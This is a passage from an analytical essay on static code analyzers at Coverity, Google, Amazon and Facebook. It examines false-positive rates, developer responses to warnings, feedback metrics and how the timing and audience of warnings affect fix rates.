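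Misunderstandings like these could set off the spiral of distrust as easily as real false positives could. Coverity's staff had expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but this experience changed their minds. The misunderstandings also make the 30% figure harder to interpret, because a customer's count of false positives includes the customer's own mistakes.

The company therefore began to judge checkers by how easily a user could follow their reasoning. To confirm a report, the user has to repeat every step of the analysis in their head, so each extra step makes it easier to get lost. For many years Coverity left out checkers for concurrency errors, which depend on the timing of parts of a program that run at once, because these errors were hard to explain to users, though not especially hard to find. In their talk, Chou and colleagues say that statistical inference also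 required too much sophistication from users. In some respects the commercial product had weaker checkers than the research system it came from.

Filtering had no such limit, because users never see a warning that the tool has removed. A common pattern in Linux shows the difference:

```c
if (do_lock) lock();
/* do some work */
if (do_lock) unlock();
```

A simple checker treats the two conditions as unrelated and finds four paths, one of which takes the lock and never releases it. If `do_lock` doesn't change in between, that path is impossible. A more advanced analysis can prove this and drop the warning, and the proof can be any length because nobody has to read it. By 2011 Coverity was using several such filters and ran them only on suspected faults to save computing time.

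Mistakes in filtering are also hard to notice, because users complain about false positives but rarely about faults the tool never reports. An error made the early research tool ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months before anyone found out. Chou and colleagues say the company favoured fixes for false positives even when they made the tool miss real faults. A tool can therefore become more popular while its recall gets worse.

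### The same warnings after every upgrade

Coverity's staff use the word "churn" for changes in the set of reported faults from one release to the next. Customers wanted almost no churn, even after they had changed their code. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool had found about 2,400 errors, and the programmers had fixed about 1,200 of them. After an upgrade, the total was 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work and because the old version had missed so much.

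Removing bad warnings could also cause trouble. The talk describes a trial that began with 700 reports. The company then improved the tool and removed 300 false positives, so a customer who ran it again before buying would see 43% of the results disappear.

The company tried to keep churn below 5% per release. This ruled out many improvements, because nobody could guarantee in advance how much they would change the results. It also ruled out random search, a simple way to explore programs that have too many paths to check one by one. Even if each release replaced only 5% of the warnings, 40% of the original list would be gone after ten releases.

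Users wanted the same results each time, which also worked against ranking. Coverity still ranked its reports in 2005, but the later talk lists inference and ranking among the things the product went without for this reason. Engler guesses that the product lost a factor of ten as a result, but he gives no data.

According to Chou, the market preferred baselining to ranking. In baselining, a company records all the warnings about its existing code, sets them aside, and asks programmers to deal only with new ones. Coverity's rule of thumb was that customers would fix everything if there were fewer than 1,000 warnings and baseline if there were more. The reasoning is similar to that behind the survivor effect at Google, and it also fails to account for security holes in old code.

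### Why false positives pile up

False positives make up a growing share of a tool's warnings as developers fix the real faults and the false warnings remain. *False positives over time* (Chou, 2005) treats this as a problem for any company that keeps using an analyzer.

Suppose a new tool gives 100 warnings, of which 20 are false, and developers fix half of the remaining real faults in each round:

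| | Real | False | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After one round | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| After two | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| After three | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The tool's false-positive rate meets Coverity's 20% target on the first day but exceeds the 30% danger level after one round of repairs. New code slows the rise by adding new warnings, but the old false ones remain.

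As one remedy, Coverity reapplied a user's false-positive label on later runs, even if the surrounding code had moved. Users then saw mostly new warnings, and the false-positive rate they experienced stayed closer to the checker's rate on new code. Customers didn't mind marking a report once, but they wrote to the support team if it came back. Chou's other remedies include changing the code so that the warning goes away and adding a note in the code for the analyzer. Both can stop working when a new version of the tool analyzes code differently.

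If a user misunderstands a report, as described above, and marks a real fault as false, the system will store that verdict and hide the fault from everyone else as well.

### Did Linux developers avoid the worst checkers?

The 30% and 20% figures are a vendor's observations, not experimental results. Coverity's staff call their experience "a single data point" and don't say how they arrived at 30%. They also saw many customers during sales trials, where a bad first impression loses the sale, which is different from losing users' attention over years of use. In interviews and surveys, developers also complain about false positives and unclear messages, but records of what they did with real warnings are better evidence.

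Guo and Engler, in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, studied 2,125 Coverity reports on Linux from 2006 and 2007. The project had no policy that forced anyone to look at them. Developers triaged 61%, meaning that someone marked the report as a true bug, a false positive or "unsure". If false positives drive people away, the checkers with the most of them should have the lowest triage rates. These are the seven largest groups of reports with a clear pattern to compare, plus the small one for negative return values:

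| Checker | Reports | Rank by false-positive rate (1 = lowest of 12) | Triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer used before a null test | 256 | 2 | 57% |
| Resource leak | 302 | 4 | 54% |
| Dead code | 266 | 6 | 82% |
| Null pointer use | 505 | 7 | 51% |
| Static buffer overrun | 288 | 8 | 79% |
| Negative return value | 42 | 10 | 38% |
| Use after free | 225 | 11 | 49% |
| Null return value | 153 | 12 | 50% |

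The three checkers with the highest false-positive rates had the lowest triage rates, but among the other nine the two rates were almost uncorrelated. For example, developers looked at 79% of the buffer overrun reports but only 57% of the reports about pointers used before a null test, although the null-test checker was wrong less often. Across all 12 checkers, Guo and Engler found a rank correlation of −0.49 between false-positive rate and triage rate, which could arise by chance about one time in ten with so few checkers.

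Severity explains some of the exceptions, since a buffer overrun can open a security hole. Difficulty may explain part of the rest, since checking a warning about a null or negative return value requires reading both the function that returns it and the one that uses it. One developer told Guo and Engler about skipping reports that looked too hard to diagnose, or that looked false but required more knowledge of the code to confirm.

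Changes in triage rates over time come closer to testing the spiral. For the two checkers with the highest false-positive rates, developers triaged 72% of the reports in the first scan. In later scans they triaged 37% of the null return values and 41% of the uses after free, while the rate for all checkers fell only from 63% to 59%. Guo and Engler attribute the two drops to false positives. But the rate for the checker with the third-highest false-positive rate rose from 36% to 43%. The later reports also concerned different code, so we can't tell whether equally good warnings got less attention.

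Results for individual files were similar. When developers had marked a report in a file as a true bug, they triaged 67% of the reports in that file in the next scan. After a false positive they triaged 56%, and when they had triaged nothing they triaged 50%. Since they triaged more after a false positive than after no triage at all, it evidently also mattered whether anyone cared about the file.

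Some of this lost attention may have been sensible. Because false positives cluster, a developer who skips the next report after a false one does roughly what Feedback-Rank would do. Skipping reports does harm only if they point to real bugs, and the study couldn't measure that because nobody had judged the skipped reports.

### Projects that kept using Coverity

Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams (2019), in *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, tracked 39,495 Coverity warnings in five open-source projects. They counted a warning as fixed if it disappeared after someone changed the file, unless the change deleted the file or suppressed the warning. The median fix rate was 36.7%. This may be somewhat too high, because the change could have been unrelated to the fault, but the projects ran Coverity every few days, which left little time for unrelated changes between runs.

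The last column below is the share of false positives among warnings that developers labelled as bugs, false positives or intentional code.

| Project | Warnings | Fixed | Marked false positive | False positives among labelled warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 17,133 | 36.7% | 4.3% | 34% |
| Firefox | 12,945 | 48.4% | 7.4% | 32% |
| Samba | 4,186 | 27.4% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Kodi | 2,325 | 49.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
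| oVirt-engine | 2,906 | 31.3% | 44.0% | 82% |

The last two columns give only a rough range for the false-positive rate. The first is probably too low, because developers left most warnings in four of the projects without any such label. The second may be too high, because a developer has to label a false positive to silence it but can fix a real fault without labelling anything. For Linux, the range is 4% to 34%, which is too wide to tell whether Coverity met its 20% target.

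oVirt-engine, the only Java project of the five, is more informative. Its developers marked 44% of all warnings as false positives, well above the supposed danger level, and the project still ran Coverity about once a day. One checker, for useless function calls, gave 494 warnings, of which developers fixed 1.6%. Another, for bad casts between object types, gave 197, and they fixed 91%. The project told Imtiaz and colleagues that it never disabled checkers. Perhaps the developers had learned which kinds of warning to read, in which case the average rate would matter less to them than the rate of each checker.

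So 30% is not a hard limit. But Imtiaz and colleagues chose only projects that had used Coverity for at least five years, so any project that gave up on it early is missing from the data. The study therefore can't show how often a high rate makes people stop using the tool.

The study does describe large bursts of warnings that soon disappeared. In August 2016, a faulty Coverity update produced 3,085 warnings about commas in Firefox, which disappeared within two weeks. That November, a single analysis of Linux reported 18,016 parse errors, more than all the Linux warnings in the table, which disappeared the same day. The researchers excluded both episodes from their figures. Even among the warnings they kept, between 12% and 45% in each project disappeared for reasons they couldn't determine, which could include tool updates, new settings or changes elsewhere in the code.

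The median fix changed four lines in the affected file, yet the median time before a fix was 96 days. Such small edits can hardly explain a three-month wait, although developers may have chosen the easy repairs and left the hard ones. Coverity's severity labels were significantly linked to the delay only in Kodi, where developers fixed the more severe warnings sooner.

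## Google's Tricorder: a 10% limit enforced by user feedback

In the projects that used Coverity, even small fixes often came months after the warning. Tricorder, the platform that replaced FindBugs in Google's code review, went into service in July 2013 and shows developers warnings while they are still working on the code. Its team wanted fewer than 10% of the warnings shown in review to be effective false positives, and enforced the limit by counting clicks on a few buttons. Developers kept using Tricorder, as they had not with FindBugs. But the clicks measure something much narrower than the share of warnings that developers ignore, and the 10% limit was close to arbitrary.

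### Warnings as review comments

When an author sends a change for review, Tricorder runs its checkers and posts their warnings as comments beside the code, where both the author and the reviewer see them. Checkers that need only the text, such as a check for overlong lines, run first. Others wait until the build system has worked out which programs the change affects, or has compiled them. The team expects results within 5 to 10 minutes. Reviews of changes longer than one line take over an hour on average, so the author and reviewer usually have time to act on the warnings.

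By default, Tricorder shows most warnings only if they concern lines that the author changed. This has much the same effect as the baselining that Coverity's customers preferred, but nobody has to keep a list of old warnings. Some checkers are exempt because a change can cause a problem on a line that the author didn't change. For example, if an author deletes the only code that uses a variable, the line that declares the variable stays the same, but the variable is now useless.

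Authors may ignore a warning, but the reviewer can see that they did. Many warnings come with a proposed fix that the author can apply from the review page. Sadowski and colleagues think these fixes help partly because they explain the warning. The 16 checkers they describe are all simple, and none traces paths through a program as Coverity does.

### Four tests for a new checker

Anyone at Google can write a checker, but the Tricorder team decides whether to run it. In 2015 it had four criteria:

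1. The warning should be easy to understand and the fix should be clear. A score for how complicated a function is fails this test, and so does a prediction that a certain file probably contains bugs, because neither tells the author what to change.
2. Developers should feel that the warning points to an actual issue at least 90% of the time. To estimate this, the team runs the checker on existing code and goes through a sample by hand.
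3. The issue should have the potential for significant impact, which experts in the programming language judge.
4. The warning should turn up occasionally, but not too often.

The fourth criterion is partly meant to avoid overwhelming people. It also rests on the same reasoning as the survivor effect, that a pattern found all over Google's working code probably isn't doing much harm. Security holes are again an exception. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* also lists four criteria, but it splits the first in two and drops the one about frequency without explanation.

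Because of the survivor effect, a checker should have a higher false-positive rate on existing code than on new code, so the second test is probably harder to pass than it looks.

### Where the 10% came from

Sadowski and colleagues write that their 10% threshold matches the one used by other platforms, such as Coverity. They cite a press release in which Coverity (2013) reported a false-positive rate of 9.7% in open-source projects. The 9.7% is a measured result, whereas Coverity's staff gave their target as under 20% for stable checkers. According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the first author initially chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to be a sweet spot for developer satisfaction.

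The 10% limit was the Tricorder team's own policy, and the team itself disabled checkers. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, says that in Google's experience developers routinely dismissed or disabled analyzers with false-positive rates above about 10%, but the Tricorder paper reports no such result. Google hasn't published a comparison with a limit of 5% or 20%, so there is no way to tell whether 10% works better than either.

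This weakens one argument for the lost-attention hypothesis. Under the break-even rule, a 10% limit would make sense if one bad warning caused a developer to overlook about nine good ones. If Google picked the limit without measuring anything, it is hardly evidence that developers overlook that many.

### Checks that stop the build

Google is much stricter about checks that run in the compiler, where a warning stops the program from building. These must have essentially no effective false positives. This fits the break-even rule because the cost C is much higher in the compiler. A developer can skip a bad comment in review but has to change correct code to get past a bad compiler error. A compiler check must also concern correctness, not style, and should come with an automatic fix where possible.

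"Essentially no" refers to code that people write in practice. A check may be wrong in theory about some unusual construction, but if Google's style rules forbid that construction, no one sees the mistake.

Many of these checks belong to Error Prone, Google's extension of the Java compiler. The first one looked for swapped arguments like these:

```java
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);   // wrong
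checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null");   // right
```

The function is supposed to stop the program if `uid` is missing. The first version tests the error message instead, which is always there, so the test always passes.

Switching on this check would have broken every program that already contained the mistake. The Error Prone team therefore ran it over the whole codebase, generated a fix for each case and sent the fixes to the teams that owned the code. The Error Prone team made the check a compiler error once the owners had approved all the fixes. Coverity's customers, by contrast, commonly set old warnings aside instead of fixing the faults behind them.

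In a survey, 57% of the developers who received such fixes were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and only 2% were negative. Yet developers considered just 21% of these faults real problems. People seem to tolerate low-value warnings if somebody else has already fixed the fault.

Google stopped showing ordinary compiler warnings in Java and C++ because developers ignored them. A check now either breaks the build or shows its results in code review. Some checkers with higher false-positive rates report in Google's code browser instead, where specialist teams, such as security teams, can turn the results on and sift through them without distracting other developers.

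### Removing severity ratings and personal settings

Google's review tool originally let each user hide particular style checkers or set a minimum confidence level. When the team removed these settings, users immediately complained. According to Google's book on its engineering practice, the team asked people what annoyed them and found faults that the settings had concealed. The C++ style checker had been running on Objective-C files, and Objective-C programmers had simply hidden its comments. The team also turned off the HTML checker, because it was so rarely useful that people who wrote HTML typically suppressed it.

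The team also removed all priority and severity ratings. People tend to use ratings to filter warnings in different ways, which had already hurt FindBugs. Sadowski and colleagues report that without ratings, the team improved or removed low-priority checks, received bug reports about broken checkers, and heard far fewer complaints about inconsistent views. They give no before-and-after figures.

Without ratings, an author can't tell from the label whether a comment is about a crash or a missing space. This is probably a small loss, since in the FindBugs fixit the tool's rank barely predicted what engineers thought of a single warning. The rank was useful for large batches of warnings, but Tricorder rarely shows that many at once. The median change has only one finding, even counting those on unchanged lines.

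Projects can still have their own settings. If people disagree about a checker, the team makes it optional, and a project can turn it on for everyone who works on its code. By January 2018 there were about 70 optional checkers, and 2,500 projects used at least one. According to Google's book, users first worried that a checker for Java readability would be too noisy, but eventually wanted more results. This looks like the reverse of Coverity's spiral of distrust, although it is only an anecdote.

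### The not-useful rate

Each Tricorder comment has a "Not useful" button for authors and reviewers. Reviewers also have a "Please fix" button, which asks the author to deal with the warning, and authors can click "Apply fix" if there is a proposed one. From these clicks the team calculates a rate for each checker:

**not-useful rate = NOT USEFUL / (NOT USEFUL + PLEASE FIX + APPLY FIX)**

At 10% or more, the checker goes on probation and its writer has to show progress. Above 25%, the team may turn the checker off immediately, though in practice it usually worked with the writer first. The 2018 account describes a stricter policy, under which the team disables a checker above 10% until the writer improves it.

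The overall rate was typically about 5% in late 2014, and under 4% without the checkers on probation. The most successful checkers had rates of 0–3%. One checker, which examines Java documentation comments, was already off probation when a bug in week 24 sharply raised its rate. Its writer used the clicks and bug reports to find the cause, and released a fix in week 33. The rate works well for spotting when a checker has suddenly got worse.

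The 10% limit is less reliable for checkers with few clicks. A checker with 20 clicks a week and a long-run rate of 5% will reach 10% by chance in about one week out of four. With 200 clicks a week, that would almost never happen. It therefore makes sense to talk to a checker's writer before turning the checker off.

| | 2015 paper, average day | January 2018, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Code analyzed | 31,000 versions of changes | about 50,000 changes |
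| Checkers | about 30 | 146 |
| "Please fix" clicks | 716 | more than 5,000 |
| "Apply fix" clicks | not given | about 3,000 |
| "Not useful" clicks | 48 | 250 |
| "Not useful" as a share of "not useful" and "please fix" | 6.3% | 4.8% |

The 2018 rate is about 3% when applied fixes are included, as in the formula. Google's book repeats the 2018 click counts and gives Tricorder's overall "effective false-positive rate" as just below 5%. This closely matches the 4.8% in the table, so the book's figure is probably a click ratio too.

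The overall rate also reflects style findings more than bug findings. A bundle of style checkers produced roughly 79,000 of the 93,000 daily findings in the 2015 paper and received 416 of the 716 "please fix" clicks. Error Prone's review checks produced about 80 findings a day.

### The correct checker that drew complaints

In 2014 the Error Prone team added a check for calls to a function in Guava, Google's Java library, that inserts values into a message. It would flag a call like this:

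```java
checkArgument(n > 0, "Expected a positive number, got %d", n);
```

Many programming languages use `%d` to mark the place for a whole number. This function recognizes only `%s`, so `n` has no matching marker, and the check warned that the call had too many arguments. Developers counted one marker and one argument and concluded that the check was wrong. About once a week, somebody clicked "Not useful" and filed a bug report about a correct warning.

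The team changed the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`, and the complaints stopped. Coverity dropped some checkers because its customers couldn't follow them, but this checker needed only one more sentence in its message. Misreadings of the message also caused 75% of the bug reports for one Tricorder checker, and better wording or a link to documentation fixed them.

The example also shows that measuring the not-useful rate can expose problems that don't appear in the false-positive rate. None of the disputed warnings from this check were false positives, so a team that measured only accuracy would have had no reason to change it.

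### What the clicks leave out

According to the 2015 paper, Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, and people clicked "Please fix" or "Not useful" on 764 of them (0.8%). The review page never displayed most findings, because they were on unchanged lines. Google couldn't measure how many findings people saw, so the share of those that got a click is unknown.

Without that number, we can infer very little from the clicks about the share of effective false positives, which include warnings that developers silently ignore. Suppose people saw 10,000 of the findings. If authors fixed everything except the 48 they called not useful, the share would be 0.5%. If they fixed only the 716 that reviewers asked them to fix, it would be 93%, even though the not-useful rate would be the same.

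Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Many code authors fix a warning before the reviewer sees it, or make the repair in their own editor, so the counts of "please fix" and "apply fix" are too low, which pushes the "Not useful" rate up. Developers may also ignore a warning instead of clicking "Not useful", which pushes the rate down, and they sometimes click by accident. The researchers still consider the clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance". That description is fair, because a boring warning that everyone ignores doesn't annoy anyone enough to click and can stay in the tool indefinitely.

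There is also some evidence, independent of clicks, that developers acted on the warnings. After Tricorder began to show a check for a redundant call in C++, the number of such calls in Google's codebase fell dramatically. For other checks, the number of problems fell or levelled off, and those that levelled off typically needed more complicated fixes. However, these counts don't show what share of the warnings developers ignored.

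### Following the comments nobody clicked on

The best later evidence comes from Google's mutation testing service, which posts its results in the same review tool. The service makes a small change to the new code, such as deleting a line, and runs the tests. If they still pass, it posts a comment showing the change, called a mutant. The comment points out a gap in the tests rather than a fault in the code, but the author has to make much the same decision about whether to act.

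Explicit feedback is rare here too. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that 66,798 of 2,110,489 of these comments, or 3%, received any. Judging by that feedback, the share of worthwhile mutants rose from 15% to 89%, mostly because the service stopped altering code that nobody wants to test, such as logging statements. The service also caps its comments at an average of seven per file in a change, since too many might make developers give up on it. Each project chooses whether to turn the service on, so its users are a favourable audience (*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, 2021).

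If 89% of mutants are worthwhile, about 11% should be effective false positives. In *Please fix this mutant*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2023) checked what developers did with 2,806 mutants, including 2,189 that nobody had clicked on. Developers resolved 60% of the mutants that a reviewer had marked "please fix" and 38% of the whole sample, usually by adding a test. The 62% of the sample they left unresolved is more than five times the 11% that the feedback suggests.

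The sample deliberately included extra comments with clicks, but that can't explain the gap. The published figures imply that developers resolved between 36% and 40% of the mutants that nobody clicked on, so a sample with the usual proportion of clicks would give a similar result. Some of the 62% weren't rejections, since developers sometimes left the work for a later change or had a test elsewhere that the service hadn't run. But developers may also have resolved some of the 38% with tests they would have written anyway.

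Mutants are not bug warnings, and Tricorder's other checkers may do better. But if their numbers are even roughly similar, Google tolerates many more unheeded comments than a 10% limit implies. Its practice would then be closer to the break-even rule, which allowed a large majority of warnings to be useless.

Google has continued to use this kind of ratio. *MuRS* (Chen, Salawa and colleagues, 2023) describes the share of negative feedback as an indicator of effective false positives. The MuRS system groups mutants by the form of the code and ranks new ones by how developers reacted to earlier ones in the same group. In a trial that randomly assigned half of Google's code reviews to MuRS, negative feedback was 11.45%, compared with 12.41% under the existing system.

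They also calculated what would happen if the system suppressed the groups with the worst records. At one threshold it would have hidden 49% of the comments that developers disliked and 12% of those they liked. Because liked comments are far more common, it would have hidden more of them than disliked ones. Out of every 1,000 comments with feedback, 124 were disliked and 876 liked, so the system would have hidden about 61 disliked comments and 105 liked ones. The share of disliked comments would have dropped from 12.4% to 7.6%, below the 10% limit. Developers would be better off only if a bad comment harms them at least 1.7 times as much as a good one helps them, which the rate doesn't measure.

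### Amazon's alternative: code that draws no warning

Amazon runs a similar tool, CodeGuru Reviewer, in its own code reviews. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, argue that the main benefit of a good checker is that developers learn to stop making the mistake, which neither feedback nor the fix rate measures. For example, a developer warned about a weak encryption method may be unable to change it now because another program depends on it, but may choose a better one in the next project. The fix rate counts the original warning as a failure and doesn't record the later improvement.

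Luo and colleagues therefore count true negatives, which they define as code that a checker could have flagged but didn't. To avoid deciding what counts as a sound place in code, they count only code changes that use the functions a checker is about. For a checker that looks for files left open, a change counts if it calls a function that opens files.

That checker had flagged changes by 246 developers, and 142 of them (58%) fixed the problem before merging the change. Later, 62 of the 246 made another change that used the same functions. Of these, 48 got no warning, and only 4 of the other 14 (29%) fixed the problem. The fix rate halved even though most of the developers were now writing correct code. Luo and colleagues explain that developers who agree with a checker stop triggering it, so its remaining warnings go mainly to people who disagree. For the same reason, Google's not-useful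 rate could rise as developers learn from a good checker.

The two approaches rank Amazon's five checkers differently. The last column shows the share of developers with at least three relevant changes who left the problem in at least half of their later ones.

| What the checker looks for | Negative share of feedback | Developers who mostly didn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Files left open | 15% | 19% |
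| Ignored failures in database batches | 25% | 28% |
| Web functions that accept any type of request | 10% | 38% |
| Ignored failures in message batches | 18% | 46% |
| Storage with no expected owner | 38% | 81% |

The storage checker ranks last on both measures. The web functions checker has the best feedback, but more than a third of developers mostly didn't comply with it. The database checker has worse feedback than the similar checker for messages, yet more developers followed it. The feedback column is approximate because a language model classified the developers' written comments as positive or negative with just over 80% accuracy.

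True negatives may overstate how much developers learn. Developers enter the data only when they trigger a warning, so their next change is likely to look better even if they have learned nothing. Suppose every developer leaves a file open in 23% of relevant changes and never improves. All the first changes in the data would have the fault, and 77% of the second changes would be clean, which is the share Luo and colleagues found (48 of 62). To separate learning from this selection effect, they would need to know how often the same developers closed the file before their first warning, but they started counting only after it.

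They call the work an experiment and don't claim statistical significance. They also doubt that the method suits every kind of fault. A developer can learn that a file needs closing, but everyone already knows not to divide by zero, and those who do it have usually done it by accident.

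## Facebook's Infer and Zoncolan: when warnings are shown, and to whom

When Google moved FindBugs' warnings from a dashboard into code review, it also changed which warnings it showed, so the effect of the timing was hard to isolate. Facebook made a cleaner comparison with its own analyzer, Infer. Developers ignored almost every warning in a nightly list, but fixed over 70% once Infer posted its warnings during code review. With Zoncolan, a tool for finding security faults, Facebook shows programmers the kinds of warning that are rarely wrong and shows security engineers the rest.

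### How Infer keeps up with code review

Facebook acquired Infer in 2013 when it bought the startup Monoidics. The tool looks for null pointer errors, leaks and similar faults in Java, Objective-C and C++ code. Unlike Tricorder's simple checkers, it follows values from one function into another. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it found a null pointer error whose explanation had 61 steps across several functions.

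Analysis this deep is usually too slow for code review. Infer saves time by summarizing what each function needs to run safely and what is true after it runs. When other code calls that function, Infer uses the summary instead of analyzing the function again. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues explain in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that Facebook analyzed its whole mobile codebase every night, which could take over four hours, and stored the summaries. When a developer proposed a change, Infer had to analyze only the changed functions and those that depended on them, so it could comment within about ten minutes.

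### From a nightly list to review comments

At first, Infer ran only at night, on the whole Android codebase. Its team read through the warnings and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost nobody acted on these warnings, although the team thought fewer than 20% of Infer's warnings were false. The team then ran the same analysis during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%. O'Hearn (2023), in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, dates this "stark lesson" to 2014. Facebook put the recent fix rate at around 80% when it released Infer as open-source software in 2015.

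The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two reasons for it. The first was the effort of switching tasks. A developer who gets a warning about unrelated code has to stop working on one problem and start thinking about another, whereas an author whose change is under review is already thinking about that code. This advantage disappears if the warning arrives an hour later, when the author may have moved on.

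The second reason was relevance. Finding the right person to handle an old fault is hard, because whoever wrote the code may have left the company, and a developer who knows the code may now be working on something else. When a change has just introduced a fault, the warning can go to the author of the change.

Infer therefore has to distinguish new faults from old ones. It does this with a hash, a short code computed from the type of fault and the parts of the error message that don't depend on location. Line numbers wouldn't work, because adding ten lines at the top of a file changes the line number of every old warning below them. Infer analyzes the code with and without the change, and by default reports only the warnings whose hashes are new. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) report in *RacerD* that renaming a class or function can still make an old fault look new.

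RacerD is the part of Infer that looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. One code change can introduce hundreds of potential races, so showing only new warnings wasn't enough to keep the number down. RacerD therefore also shows at most one warning for each memory access and one for each pair of functions. This may hide a warning about a separate fault, but that warning appears when the developer fixes the first fault and runs the tool again.

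### How much of the difference was timing?

The nightly sample was small, but chance can't explain the gap. If each of 20 warnings had a 70% chance of a fix, the probability of two or fewer fixes would be below one in ten million. That calculation treats the warnings as independent, which they may not have been, but the bigger problem is that nobody randomised anything and several things changed together:

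| | Nightly list | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whole Android codebase | The proposed change |
| Faults | Of any age | Newly introduced |
| Who got the warning | A developer the team picked | The author of the change |
| Who else saw it | Not necessarily anyone | The reviewers |
| Work needed for a fix | A separate change | An edit to a change already under way |
| Result | Almost none fixed | Over 70% fixed |

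The survivor effect could account for part of the result, since the nightly list covered code that was already in use. The false-positive rate may also have changed, because false warnings accumulate in old code. The team believed the rate was under 20% but had not measured it.

The break-even rule from the start suggests that the time lost to switching tasks was not the whole explanation. If 80% of the warnings were right and each good one saved 60 minutes, checking a warning would be worthwhile unless it took more than 48 minutes, and switching tasks would have to be very slow to take it past that. The warnings probably also offered little benefit to the people who received them, either because the old faults were mostly harmless or because somebody else would gain from the repair. Calcagno and colleagues say that the whole-program lists did worse because of task switching "amongst other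 reasons".

Developers sometimes fix old faults outside code review. At Google, they fixed most of the bugs that the two triage engineers filed from FindBugs warnings. GitHub's *Found means fixed* describes "security campaigns", in which a security team selects old warnings, sets a timeline and appoints a manager, and an AI tool suggests repairs. In a sample of early customers, developers fixed 55% of the warnings in campaigns and about 10% of those outside them. GitHub sells this service, and the security teams may have picked warnings that developers would have fixed anyway. Still, these cases make it unlikely that Infer's nightly list failed only because it arrived at the wrong time.

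Facebook could have measured the effect of timing alone by randomly choosing half of the new warnings found in code review and delaying them until the next morning. The code, the author and the age of the faults would then have been similar in both groups.

### Zoncolan's three audiences

Zoncolan checks Facebook's main web codebase, more than 100 million lines of a language called Hack. It follows data that a user controls to places where that data could do harm. One of Facebook's examples involves a form for adding somebody to a group, and the risky line is roughly this:

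```php
$url = "/groups/add_member/" . $username;
```

The program sends the form to the address in `$url`. If an attacker supplies `../../users/delete_user/` as the username, the address leads to a different page, and submitting the form deletes the user's account. The username may pass through many functions before it reaches this line, which makes the fault hard to find by hand.

Security engineers first review the warnings from each new Zoncolan checker and help refine it. If the checker becomes precise enough, Facebook also runs it on proposed changes. Warnings from the most precise checkers go directly to the change's author as comments that explain how an attacker could exploit the fault. Less certain warnings go to the security engineer on call, who has limited time but can block the change. All other warnings go into a master list that security engineers can search and filter.

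Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) reports that the tool helped find more than 1,100 security issues in 2018 that needed immediate action:

| Who dealt with the warning first | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the change | Usually before the code went in | 46% |
| Security engineer on call | Before the code went in | 33% |
| Other security engineers | Usually afterwards, when a new checker ran on the whole codebase | 21% |

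Zoncolan sends low-scoring warnings to a specialist, whereas a plain threshold would hide them. Facebook can therefore be strict about which warnings programmers see without losing recall, as long as someone reads the ones sent to the specialist.

Zoncolan found most of the severe issues in code review, even though only about a third of its warning categories ran at that stage. Over six months, it stopped 211 severe issues in proposed changes and found 122 in code already in use.

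### When more false positives are acceptable

Facebook tolerates more false positives when a missed fault could do more harm. It tolerates the fewest for advice about style, more for crashes, and the most for security and privacy. Facebook's *Mariana Trench* (2021), about a similar tool for Android apps, explains that security engineers care about data flows that rarely happen in production but that an attacker could exploit. Such faults are the exception to the survivor effect.

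The best figures come from Pysa, Zoncolan's counterpart for the Python language. Facebook's *Pysa* covers 330 issues that the tool found in proposed changes in the first half of 2020:

| Judgment | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 49 | 15% |
| Real, but less severe because of mitigating circumstances | 131 | 40% |
| False positive | 150 | 45% |

A 45% false-positive rate is well above the 30% that Coverity's staff considered dangerous. But if each issue took 20 minutes to check, all 330 would take 110 hours, or a little over two hours for each significant one. That is worthwhile if it prevents an attack on Instagram, whose servers run this code.

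Who reads a warning matters as well as what fault it reports. Checking warnings is part of a security engineer's job, so it interrupts them less, and they can trace data through the code more quickly than most programmers. When a Zoncolan warning is false, the security engineer sends an explanation to the tool's developers, who use it to improve the checker, so a false positive has some value to the person who finds it. Still, Facebook warns that too many false positives could tire Pysa's users and cause them to miss real issues.

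Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since tested the choice of audience in randomised trials, though with AI-written patches that carry out a human reviewer's comment rather than with warnings. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, found that when reviewers as well as authors saw the patches, changes spent 5.5% longer in review and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. The reviewers were checking the patches even though it was up to the author to apply them, so extra information can take up people's time even when they are free to ignore it. In a second trial, Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers, and the increases shrank to 0.4% and 1.2%, neither statistically significant.

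### Counting actions and observed misses

Facebook tracks Zoncolan's action rate, which is the share of warnings that people act on, and the faults that Zoncolan should have caught but that were found some other way. Both can be observed directly, and Facebook makes no claims about Zoncolan's true error rates.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* gives Zoncolan's action rate as "above 80%" in one place and "close to 80%" in another. The figure isn't directly comparable with Infer's 70%. In code review, an action means that the author changed the code so that the warning disappeared. For the master list, it may mean just that a security engineer asked a product team for a repair. Google's FindBugs fixit showed that asking for a repair is much easier than making one.

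An action rate also doesn't directly give a false-positive rate, because developers sometimes have good reasons to leave a correct warning unfixed. They might plan to fix the fault in a later change, or the cause might be in another team's code. Developers fixed 50% of RacerD's warnings before committing the change. To estimate how often they leave correct warnings unfixed, Blackshear and colleagues looked at a checker for stored values that the program never uses. In theory this checker is never wrong, yet developers fixed only 70% of its warnings. Blackshear and colleagues called the other 30% a "tax", subtracted it from the 50% of RacerD's warnings that went unfixed, and guessed that about 20% of RacerD's warnings were false.

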